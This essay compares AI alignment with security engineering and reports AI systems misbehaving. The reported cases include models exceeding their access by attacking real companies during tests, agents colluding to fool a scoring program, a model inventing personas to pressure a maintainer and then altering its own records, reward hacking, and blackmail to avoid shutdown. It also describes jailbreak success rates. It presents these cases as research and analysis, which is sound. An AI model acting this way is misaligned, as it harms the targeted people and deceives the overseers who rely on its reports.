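Suppose an AI system designs a controller for an incubator that must never exceed 40°C (the figures here are invented). In the world model, the heater raises the temperature by at most 0.5°C a minute, the temperature never rises while the heater is off, and the thermometer is wrong by at most 0.2°C. The controller reads the thermometer every minute and turns the heater off if the reading is 39°C or above. If it leaves the heater on, the true temperature is below 39.2°C and will still be below 39.7°C a minute later. An incubator that starts cool therefore stays under the limit, whatever method the AI used to design the controller.

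The guarantee fails if sunlight falls on the incubator, because in the world model only the heater can warm it. The specification is also incomplete, since a controller that never turned the heater on would satisfy it and kill the eggs.

Critics argue that these gaps become unmanageable once an AI system acts in the open world. Nobody has a specification of "harm" that covers running a company or advising a patient, or a model that predicts how people will react to what the system tells them. Spectre supports this objection, because the processor models that programmers used for proofs left out something important for years, even though people design processors and document them in detail.

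If a verifier shows that the chance of disaster within a world model is below one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model omits something that matters, the best overall bound is about 1%. A system that searches for the plan that scores best within the model may also tend to pick plans that score well because the model is wrong, much as an attacker targets unproved code.

According to the proposal, the world model needs only enough detail for the particular specification and use, and it can be deliberately pessimistic about whatever is uncertain. For example, the incubator's model could allow for a stronger heater and some sunlight. A world model can also consist of several models with different probabilities. AI systems could help write the models, leaving people to check them.

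This is a good answer for incubators, and perhaps for power grids and medical devices, whose surroundings engineers already model. It is less convincing for the general-purpose assistants that companies are building, because much of their value comes from doing things nobody specified beforehand. Limiting powerful AI to tasks with adequate models, as supporters could propose, would give up many of the uses that make people want it.

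Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million in 2024 for a programme along these lines, led by Dalrymple. The clearest progress since then has been on the verifier, through the AI provers of 2026. Progress on the other two parts is harder to find, and the programs that AI has helped to verify run on a processor with a written description, which is an unusually well-defined environment. The Iris experiment shows how quickly an AI system's actions can go beyond what a specification covers. The checker guaranteed every proof, but the agent could also run commands on the computer. Kan and colleagues had to block some commands because they could leave stray files that spoiled every later attempt.

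## Defending neural networks against deliberately chosen inputs

People wrote the ciphers and programs described so far and could say what each part was for. A neural network instead gets its behaviour from training, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network does well on examples. A misaligned model would be a neural network, so attempts to make networks withstand hostile inputs are the closest precedent for alignment work. Most of these attempts concern the simple task of naming the object in a picture.

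### How researchers score a defence

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a network gets it wrong, although a person would hardly notice the change. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini shows a network that correctly labels a photograph as a tabby cat with 88% confidence, then labels an almost identical one as guacamole with 99% confidence. Researchers call such changes attacks, but *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that the mathematics does not require intent.

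The most used test is CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. Each picture consists of 3,072 numbers, and the attacker may shift each number by up to 8/255 of its full range, or about 3%. A network *f* is robust at a picture *x* if

*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every allowed *x*′.

The robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that the network labels correctly and keeps labelling correctly under every allowed change.

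Each picture has up to about 10^3,780 allowed versions, too many for anyone to try, so researchers attack the network and count the pictures it still classifies correctly. This count gives an upper limit on the network's true accuracy under attack, because a better attack might find more failures. A proof gives a lower limit, but most defences don't have such a proof.

### Most published defences failed when others tested them

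Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-tested nine defences that a leading conference had accepted that year. All nine were supposed to withstand an attacker who knew everything about the network. Seven of them worked mostly by hiding the network's failures from the usual tests. In the re-test, attacks completely defeated six of these seven, leaving accuracy between 0% and 9%, and partly defeated the seventh.

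The other two used adversarial training, which creates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to label them correctly. The better one kept 47% accuracy, and its designers' claims stood.

Designers then began testing their own work more carefully. In 2017 almost none tried attacks tailored to their own defence, but by 2020 nearly all did. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested thirteen more published defences and found every one weaker than its designers had reported. Most were no better than having no defence. The re-test needed no new techniques, so the designers could have found the failures themselves. Schneier observed that anyone can design a cipher that they cannot break themselves, and the same seems to be true of these defences.

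This record is worse than that of new ciphers. Seven of the nine defences failed (78%), compared with 48% of the entries to NIST's post-quantum contest over six years. The defences had also passed peer review, while NIST accepted any complete entry. But nine is a small sample, and it left out two defences with proofs and one that claimed less. Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so that sample isn't random either. They concluded only that nobody had tested the underlying techniques well enough to know whether they were worthless.

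### A benchmark that stopped improving

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, runs the same set of attacks on every entry and lowers a score when someone finds a stronger attack. These are some of its CIFAR-10 results:

| Defence published | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.78% | 0% |
| 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| October 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
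| 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The score under attack rose by 22 points in about two and a half years, then by only eight points in almost four years. The network that set the 2024 record, 73.71%, still led the leaderboard in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked it first in June. Another 2024 entry first scored 75.28%, but a stronger attack reduced its score to 73.10%.

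The recent standstill may be partly due to fewer people trying to beat the record. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Position* that the field has shifted its attention to language models.

The benchmark is also partly flawed, because some of the altered pictures no longer match their labels. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), which set the record, also reports a small study that showed people the altered pictures that had fooled the network. From this study, the paper estimates that people would score only about 90% on the benchmark. That is a fairer target than 100%, and it leaves a gap of about 16 points instead of 26.

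Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that closing even that gap with current methods would take 25,000 of the best chips of 2024 about 3,000 years.

Defences also make networks less accurate on ordinary inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 96 of the defended CIFAR-10 networks on the leaderboard with undefended ones of the same or similar design. On average, the defended networks were 7.6 points less accurate on unaltered pictures.

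### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

The board game Go is a good test of whether a sufficiently capable system avoids such mistakes, because the best programs play far better than any person, the rules limit the available moves, and everyone agrees on what counts as winning.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent that beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in more than 97% of games. Training the opponent took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The opponent lost to amateurs, but it had learned to steer KataGo into a kind of position that KataGo misjudged and that amateurs easily learn to handle.

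Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already tried the first, which was to add examples of the troublesome positions to the program's training. The second put the program through nine rounds in which an opponent learned to beat it and it learned to resist. The third replaced the network with one of a different type. An opponent trained against each version still won often:

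| Defence | Opponent's win rate | Search steps per move by the program |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 4,096 |
| Examples of the troublesome positions | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| A different type of network | 78% | 65,536 |

Researchers estimate that KataGo is already superhuman when it searches 64 steps per move. After nine rounds of adversarial training, a version searching 512 steps per move still lost 81% of its games to an opponent trained with less than 5% as much computation. The same opponent won only 4% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 steps, so the defence had made attacks harder without stopping them.

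The programs learned to beat particular opponents. After extra training, KataGo never lost to the original opponent, and in the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that training on enough attacks might eventually produce a secure program. But most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the old one, which suggests that the programs learned to handle particular examples without learning the general idea that amateurs pick up.

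### Carlini's warning to alignment researchers

*Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024) summarizes a talk Carlini gave to alignment researchers on 21 July 2024. He said his own field had written over nine thousand papers in ten years and made very limited progress on one small problem. He cited the plateau on CIFAR-10 as evidence that even the best work had stalled.

Carlini found this especially worrying because image defences are easy to test. A computer can search for an image network's failures automatically, whereas people often have to find software bugs one at a time. Carlini said he could tell within two days whether an image defence worked, yet researchers kept publishing defences that failed.

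Alignment researchers may not have that advantage. The goal for an image network is exact, because the label should stay the same. Nobody has a formula that returns 1 whenever a model gives instructions for building a bomb and 0 otherwise, and "acting against its developers' intentions" is even vaguer. Without a formula, an automatic search has no definite target, so testing depends on what people think to try. Carlini feared that alignment would repeat his field's history, except that nobody could tell which defences had failed.

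Rando, Carlini and colleagues note that researchers often use one AI model to judge whether another's answer is harmful, but the judge makes mistakes and can be fooled. They add that a model that refuses every request would look perfectly safe, so a test must also measure usefulness, which is subjective. And because companies change their models without notice, outsiders often cannot repeat a test.

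An audience member asked whether text might be easier to defend than images, since it gives an attacker far fewer options. Carlini agreed that it might, but said he would not know how to tell whether someone had succeeded. His reasons therefore show that progress in alignment will be harder to measure, but not necessarily harder to make. He advised the audience to choose problems they could solve without also solving adversarial examples.

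### Do chosen inputs predict ordinary failures?

Many alignment researchers worry less about outside attackers than about a model that starts deceiving its users unprompted. Carlini replies that an adversary provides an estimate of the worst case, because if someone trying to make a model deceive people cannot do it, the model will not do it by chance either.

This reasoning is sound if the adversary searched well and could have chosen any input the model will meet in use. The thirteen defences re-tested in 2020 show how easily a search can fall short. The CIFAR-10 test fails the second condition because it limits the adversary to changes of 3%. Fog or an odd camera angle changes a picture by much more, so a network with a perfect score could still fail in bad weather.

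The argument also doesn't work in reverse, because a successful attack is poor evidence of how often the model will fail in ordinary use. The undefended network on the leaderboard gets nothing right under attack but labels almost 95% of ordinary pictures correctly, and KataGo is superhuman except against opponents that exploit its weakness.

A neural network's ordinary mistakes can look quite different from its mistakes on adversarial examples. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, studied an artificial task with a known right answer for every picture. The network's ordinary mistakes were mostly on borderline cases that people also find hard, but adversarial examples turned up almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. Allowing only altered pictures that could have occurred naturally in the task removed 90% of the adversarial errors, and most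 of the remaining ones were also borderline cases.

On the other side, *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) argues that errors on deliberately chosen inputs and errors on randomly altered ones have the same source. Even networks trained on noisy pictures misclassified some randomly altered versions of most test pictures.

Geometry shows how both papers could be right. Treat a CIFAR-10 picture as a point in 3,072-dimensional space, and suppose the network changes its answer at a flat boundary nearby. If random noise pushes the point across the boundary 1% of the time, the noise is typically about 24 times as long as the distance to the boundary. A change aimed straight at the boundary can therefore be about 1/24 the size of the noise and still succeed every time. Random noise that small would have only about a 1 in 10^669 chance of crossing the boundary.

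If a model occasionally fails in heavy noise, it can thus follow that a tiny, deliberately chosen change will always make it fail. But we can learn almost nothing from the success of such a change about how often small accidental ones will cause trouble. The important question for alignment is whether something selects for the inputs on which a model fails, as a human attacker does and as training itself might.

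### Small guarantees and weaker attackers

Carlini conceded that researchers in his field may have chosen too hard a problem. The benchmark's attacker can see the whole network and change every pixel, which few real attackers can do. But the benchmark is also too easy in one respect, because a real attacker doesn't have to keep the changes small.

Some defences come with proofs. Brau and colleagues explain a type of network that limits how fast its scores can change. The network gives each possible label a score and picks the highest. Let *L* be the most the list of scores can move for each unit of change in the picture, with both measured as ordinary straight-line distances. If the top two scores are *s*₁ and *s*₂, no change shorter than

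*r* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / (√2 × *L*)

can alter the answer. For example, if *L* is 1 and the top scores are 0.9 and 0.2, *r* is about 0.49. The calculation requires running the network only once, and no future attack can overturn the result.

These guarantees cover only small changes, and only some pictures. *LipNeXt* (2026) compares the leading networks of this type on CIFAR-10. The best guarantee covers 49% of the test pictures for changes up to a length of 108/255, or about 0.42, and that network labels only 71.6% of unaltered pictures correctly. RobustBench allows changes up to about four times as long.

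One network on RobustBench has a proof that its accuracy stays at or above 32.24% under every change to the pictures that the benchmark allows. The leaderboard's attacks reduce its accuracy to 32.64%, so its true worst-case accuracy lies between the two figures. But the network classifies fewer than half of unaltered pictures correctly.

A certificate also shows only that an answer will stay the same, so a network that classifies a truck as a ship with high confidence will keep doing so. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no defence yet combines guarantees, practical protection and the ability to work on large models.

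Partial protection can still be useful. The Go defences increased the resources needed for a successful attack, and the layers of safeguards that companies now put around language models have made misuse harder. As Gaynor points out for software, a defence succeeds if defeating it takes more resources than the attacker would gain. Partial protection is less reassuring where a single failure would be catastrophic.

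In *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (Schneier on Security), Schneier is more hopeful than Carlini about the long run. He compares machine learning security to cryptography in the 1990s, when researchers also broke new defences soon after publication, and notes that cryptography later became more stable. He expects most real attackers to attack the ordinary software around a network anyway. For instance, someone who breaks into the computer and swaps the labels "gun" and "turtle" doesn't need an adversarial example.

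Cryptographers with a sound design can stay ahead of attackers with little extra computation by lengthening the key. Nobody has found anything similar for neural networks. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their record-setting network on 300 million synthetic images, using more computation than the previous record holder, and improved accuracy under attack by about three percentage points.

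## Whether alignment faces an opponent at all

A cipher has opponents from the day its designers publish it, but an AI model under development may not have any, since its developers are building it themselves and hope it will be on their side. If nothing is searching for gaps in their work, the failure rates of ciphers and image defences may be a poor guide to how likely alignment is to fail.

### The case for treating alignment as security

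Yudkowsky argues in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* that rare failures become likely whenever something selects for them, even if it isn't hostile. A capable AI system selects strongly because it searches many possible plans for the one that best meets its goal. If the goal differs slightly from what the developers wanted, the best plan may exploit the difference.

A standard example is AIXI, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter for an agent that always picks the actions that will bring it the most reward. Hutter imagined that people would train the agent by controlling its reward signal. Hutter's student Nick Hay pointed out that the agent could get more reward by seizing the signal from them than by earning it. The agent would be working as designed, and it would not need a grudge against anyone.

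The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested rewarding an AI for finding better ways to compress the data it observes, which he expected would lead it to science and art. But an AI could score much higher by filling its surroundings with encrypted strings of zeros and then revealing the key, because data that had looked random would suddenly compress to almost nothing.

Yudkowsky thinks developers have already built the wrong thing if their AI is looking for ways to hurt people and fails only because of its restraints. A successful design would contain no adversary to restrain, but he thinks only people with a security engineer's distrust of assumptions could produce such a design. For example, someone once told him that an AI was unlikely to improve itself very fast overnight, while nobody was watching. He replied that nobody should have to guess, and that the system should pause after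 a set amount of improvement and wait for a programmer's approval, so that it is safe however fast it improves.

He also thinks engineers cannot add this robustness at the end. In the sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, he estimates that a robust version of a novel system takes at least 50% longer to build than a careless one, or two years longer, whichever is less. He says extra care multiplies the odds of success rather than adding percentage points. A fivefold improvement in the odds would raise a 15% chance to 47%, but it would only improve odds of a million to one against to 200,000 to one against, which is still hopeless.

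Yudkowsky kept to this view. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares again compare alignment with computer security, as well as with space probes and nuclear reactors.

### Pope's objection

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who in 2023 put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 5%, thinks computer security gives the wrong intuitions for alignment. A defence that stops 99% of new attacks soon stops almost none, because attackers switch to the other 1%. But he argues that a training method that gives a model good values 99% of the time will go on doing so, because the laws that govern training are not "thinking back" and the training procedure does not adapt to defeat the method. Pope agrees that a misaligned model would be an adversary once it existed, but he does not think the mere possibility of one makes today's research adversarial.

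Some users do try to trick models into breaking their rules. Pope replies that the model is not helping them, and that good values don't require perfect resistance to tricks. Enough pain, hunger or exhaustion could make anyone do wrong, yet we don't conclude that everyone has bad values. Decent people try to stay out of such situations, and a model could do the same. A chatbot is less able to avoid them than a person, though, because it has to answer whatever strangers send it.

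Pope also argues that machine learning tolerates changes that would ruin a rocket or a secure program. Engineers can often swap parts of a neural network without much effect on what it does. A reader objected that researchers choose these changes with care, and that random ones would damage a network too. Even where the tolerance is real, it only covers accidents. Image networks that handle ordinary pictures fail on pictures chosen to fool them.

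Pope would rather predict the difficulty of alignment from the record of machine learning, where pessimists have often been wrong. Theorists expected very large networks to memorize their training examples and learn nothing general. Yudkowsky assumed that generative adversarial networks, a method that trains one network to make images another cannot distinguish from real ones, took a lot of work to get right. Ian Goodfellow, who invented the method, said it worked on the first try, in less than a day.

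This is a fair challenge to Yudkowsky's forecasting, but these successes were easy to recognize. Goodfellow could see from the images that the method worked. Pope himself points out that alignment researchers seldom have such a clear signal and often disagree about whether someone has broken a proposal. In 2001, for instance, Bill Hibbard proposed building AI systems that value human happiness, which they would learn to recognize from faces and voices. Yudkowsky answered that such a system might fill the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. Pope considers this a debatable claim about how training works, and nobody can settle it by running the attack. If success is that hard to recognize, the record of ordinary machine learning is also a doubtful guide to alignment.

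### Very low failure rates without an enemy

One reply to Pope accepts that training is neutral but points out that it is still a search for a network that does well on the score and examples developers choose. Someone therefore has to work out in advance what a network that scores extremely well might be like, which takes the same suspicion as looking for holes in a cipher. Pope agreed that stopping AI systems from exploiting their instructions is the right problem to work on. He thinks researchers have already made enormous progress on it, mainly because models trained on a great deal of text can sensibly fill in what a few examples leave out.

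Ben Pace had made a related argument in 2019, in *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*. Pace compared a badly built AI to a bridge that, instead of just falling down, looks for its own weak points, hides them from the engineers and waits until it can bring down every other bridge as well. Training might not weed out such a system, according to a passage Pace quotes from Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, because a model that sought influence would also score well in training as a way to get it.

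Pace also doubts that partial understanding of a model makes it safer. Suppose prisoners work in several offices and the guards can watch only one office. The guards can reward good work there and punish any digging, so they get more useful work from the prisoners. But prisoners who were planning a tunnel will dig it in an office the guards can't watch.

A commenter on Pace's post suggested a middle position. Until a misaligned model exists, nothing is working against the developers. But one random failure could produce a model that works against them, and the failure would then be hard to correct. Developers therefore need a very low failure rate even though they have no enemy yet. Some engineers already work this way. NASA's programmers would fix a flaw that could crash a space probe only when seven planets lined up, even though no adversary could make that happen.

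The acceptable failure rate depends on what Pope's 99% refers to. If 99% of training runs produce an aligned model, and companies carry out 100 independent runs, the chance that at least one produces a misaligned model is 63%. If the method either always works or never does, and 99% is the probability that it works, that chance is only 1%. If developers can recognize a misaligned model before they rely on it, they can discard it and train another, so even a 10% failure rate might be tolerable. Pace's argument is mostly a reason to doubt that they could recognize one.

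Other critics complain that security experts have an incentive to exaggerate, because people soon forget a warning about a flaw that proves harmless but remember for years when an expert dismissed one that later caused damage. This is a good reason to distrust collections of alarming stories in both security and alignment. It is a weaker reason to distrust the contest record, which includes the designs that survived.

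### Three kinds of search

Pope and Yudkowsky often seem to be talking about different things. At least three processes could expose a flaw in an AI model, and they differ in what they look for and how well they look:

| What searches | What it searches for | How hard it searches |
|---|---|---|
| The training process | Network settings that earn a higher score | Through a huge number of attempts, but only towards higher scores |
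| A trained model with aims of its own | Actions that further those aims | As hard as its abilities allow, and it can react to safeguards |
| Outside attackers | Inputs that make the model break its developers' rules | As hard as their time and money allow |

Training makes a model exploit a flaw in the scorer more often only if doing so scores higher than honest work. In an invented example, a model does a task honestly in 9,999 of 10,000 attempts and fools the scorer in the other one. Honest attempts score 0.5 on average, and the trick scores 1. If each round of training scales the frequency of each method in proportion to its average score, the ratio of tricks to honest attempts doubles each round. After 14 rounds, the trick accounts for 62% of attempts. If the trick had scored only 0.5, it would still account for one attempt in 10,000.

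Real training is messier than this, but the example shows where each side is right. Pope's 99% method can stay at 99% as long as its failures score no higher than its successes. When a failure scores higher, training makes it common, as Yudkowsky expects. If the developers then correct the scorer and train again, the search starts afresh on the corrected version. Unlike a person, it doesn't use knowledge of the correction to get around it, but it will find the next trick that raises the score if the model ever stumbles on it. Training therefore counts as an optimizing opponent wherever the scorer can be fooled, because such an opponent needs no intent.

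Everyone in the dispute agrees that outside attackers are opponents, and these attackers search hard for ways past a model's safeguards. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports $300,000 in prizes for people who can jailbreak leading models, meaning get them to ignore their safeguards. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research group FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four leading models in July. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, but breaking those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 per model.

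Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons. The rate was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 12 tries on the Google model and about 50 on the OpenAI one. These results support Pope's contrast between security and alignment, since a safeguard that works 94% of the time gives little protection against someone who can keep trying. But the figures don't measure whether the models have harmful aims of their own.

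There is less evidence about models that pursue such aims, and the best-documented incidents of 2026 aren't quite examples of this. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests, after an error gave them internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the break-ins to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

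The models were therefore pursuing a task someone had given them, far too single-mindedly, rather than a plan of their own. This hardly mattered to the owners of the systems, because the models were still capably searching their defences for holes. But it matters a good deal to the dispute over whether alignment faces an opponent, because a model with aims of its own might have a reason to defeat its developers' attempts to retrain it, while a model that is only reckless about its task has no particular reason to.

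### How often models cheat

Reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task as intended, is the main way the training process acts as an opponent. Developers train models to do tasks by rewarding good results, and a model can sometimes get the reward more easily by cheating. If training rewards this cheating, the model can keep doing it once people use it.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes how Gray Swan tested 20 models for cheating. Each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 simulated workplaces, with five repeats of each version. A model cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or does something it had no permission to do. In one scenario, a model that had to free up storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without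 reporting the deletion.

The rates vary enormously. Most of these come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026):

| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
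| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The worst model cheated almost 80 times as often as the best. Such a wide range would be surprising if training by reward inevitably produced cheats, so this is some evidence for Pope's view that ordinary engineering can deal with the problem. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, so developers probably didn't get the low rates by training on the test.

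The test's 25 scenarios don't adapt to the model, so they measure how often it cheats when it happens to meet an opportunity, but not what it would do if further training rewarded a new kind of cheating. A low rate of cheating can also hide serious cases. InternetUA reports that in July a group of OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a security test.

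The important question for the dispute is whether cheating stays confined to the tasks where it is rewarded. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. If that happens often, a neutral search for higher scores can unintentionally produce the adversary that Pope agrees would be dangerous.

### How far alignment training carries over

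Reward hacking concerns behaviour that training encourages by mistake. A model can also misbehave because its training never covered the situation it is in. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which a model can reach its goal by doing something clearly wrong. In one, a model about to be shut down discovers that the engineer responsible is having an affair, and can blackmail him.

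In tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, Claude Sonnet 4 did the wrong thing in an average of 22% of runs. Kutasov and colleagues trained it on about 10,000 examples of a model behaving well in very similar dilemmas, but this reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also gave good ethical reasons for the behaviour, the rate fell to 3%, and with almost three times as much training text it fell to about 1%.

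A different set of examples worked just as well with a twenty-eighth as much text. In these, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. The model had no decision to make and no tools to use, yet it learned to behave better in dilemmas of its own. It also did better on a broader set of alignment tests than models trained on near-copies of the dilemmas. Other experiments used documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, along with stories about well-behaved AIs. Training on this combination cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Such improvements lasted through later training by reward.

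Kutasov and colleagues also considered whether training had accidentally rewarded the model's misbehaviour, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in its safety training. Most of that training had consisted of ordinary conversations, so in an unfamiliar dilemma the model fell back on what it had learned earlier, probably from science fiction about dangerous AIs. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. If this explanation is right, nothing had selected for blackmail, and better examples could fill the gap, much as Pope would expect.

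The result gives him less support when training does reward the wrong thing. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when training rewards cheating. They also found that a developer can get a good test score without fixing much. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on dilemmas like those in the test and almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who keeps changing the training until the score looks good is also running a search, and may end up selecting a model that does well on the test but behaves badly elsewhere.

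Seven months later, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This gloomier view is compatible with the earlier work, which found that some training carried over much better than the obvious kind. But it suggests that such successes are not yet routine, even at Anthropic, which reported them.

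Both findings concern how many situations training doesn't cover. That number matters much more if an attacker, or a model with its own aims, is looking for those situations, but neither finding shows that alignment has such an opponent.

Known alignment failures, at least, seem to behave like fixed problems rather than opponents. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI systems searched for training methods that reduce ten such failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the systems had not used and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But each of these failures already had a public test for whether a fix had worked, which the hardest alignment problems lack.

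Good behaviour in training can also be compatible with quite different values. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about how they should behave, then gave both the same alignment training. The models ended up with different values. Developers can use this to steer a model, but someone who saw only the alignment training could not have predicted which values would result. This uncertainty is central to Pace's argument.

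In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic calls most current models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. Both views are reasonable if today's failures are mostly gaps and cheating, while a more capable model might hide its aims. Developers have so far relied partly on reading the reasoning that models write as they work. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so more of that reasoning can happen where developers can't read it.

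## Where a misaligned model would resemble or differ from a human attacker

Suppose training produces a model with aims its developers did not intend and the ability to act on them. How far the history of ciphers and software applies to that model depends on how closely it would behave like a human attacker. Nobody has published a confirmed case of such a model outside deliberate experiments. The nearest evidence comes from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that AI models had attacked real companies or people during security tests.

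### Attacks on real systems during tests

Most of the attacks began in capture-the-flag exercises, where a model has to break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic examined four such incidents involving its own models. In each one, Claude's instructions wrongly stated that it had no internet access. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the exercise's fictional target. An unreleased research model and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into systems unrelated to their exercises.

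Anthropic blamed recklessness and, in the worst cases, a tendency to explain away signs that the internet was real. It found no aims beyond the exercise, no attempt at concealment and no cooperation between models in these four cases.

Meta and Google models were involved in similar incidents. CTV News reported that a Meta model hacked another company after the testing firm Irregular mistakenly gave it internet access. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reported that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies.

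The behaviour in AISI's *Incident Report* is closer to a human attacker's. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access so that models could download tools. In 10 of 122 runs, nine of them involving Mythos 5, a model used that access to act against real people or organizations. In the most serious run, the model tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The attempt failed because a human reviewer rejected the code.

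OpenAI's incident was the largest. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days investigating it on OpenAI's premises and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at the safety group Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents (copies of models working on their own tasks) had discovered a way to communicate, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them took part in the July attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given an impossible task by mistake, and they mainly tried to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could fool it.

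All these models searched for unguarded paths as a human attacker would, and some deceived people to get further. Their motives were less like an attacker's. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from a point shortly before it committed to publishing the package, and added one line telling it plainly that it was on the real internet. It never continued on its original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. When its instructions let it end an impossible task without penalty, the research model always gave up soon after losing its target. The early Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task eight times.

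A human attacker does not stop on learning that the target is real, and a model with harmful aims of its own would have no reason to either. The Claude incidents are therefore better evidence of what a misaligned model could do than of what it would choose to do. The OpenAI agents are harder to excuse, because they recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task but joined in anyway.

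### Searching for a way in, or starting inside

The last column of this table shows who gains when a misaligned model takes the place of a human attacker:

| Feature | Human attacker | Misaligned model | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Looks for paths the defender overlooked | Does the same | Neither |
| Knowledge | Can read about published defences | Can too, and may have trained on them | Neither |
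| Flaws needed | Sometimes only one | The same | Neither |
| Access | Usually starts outside | Often starts inside, with permission | Attacker |
| Upbringing | Nobody on the defender's side chose it | The developers chose the training | Defender |
| Inspection | Defenders see only what the attacker leaves behind | Developers can copy, rerun and examine it | Defender |
| Correction | Prison or persuasion | Retraining | Defender, once someone knows the fault |
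| Allies | Has to recruit people, who may refuse | May have thousands of copies | Attacker |
| Speed and cost | Needs sleep and pay | Works day and night for the price of computing | Attacker |
| Punishment | Often fears it | May not | Attacker |
| Tests | Seldom sits any for the defender | May recognize them and behave differently | Attacker |
| Skill | Comparable to the defender's | May come to exceed it | Attacker |

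The rows differ greatly in importance, and several depend on how capable the model is, so counting them would be misleading. Retraining could be useless or outweigh everything else, depending on how often developers recognize a fault in time.

Kerckhoffs's principle, that a designer should assume the enemy knows the system, applies easily to misaligned models. The OpenAI agents used a published paper about their test to work out how the scoring program would judge them. They got this partly wrong, because they thought the program would read the records of their work to see how they had found each answer. As a result, they spent much of their joint effort trying to defeat a check that did not exist.

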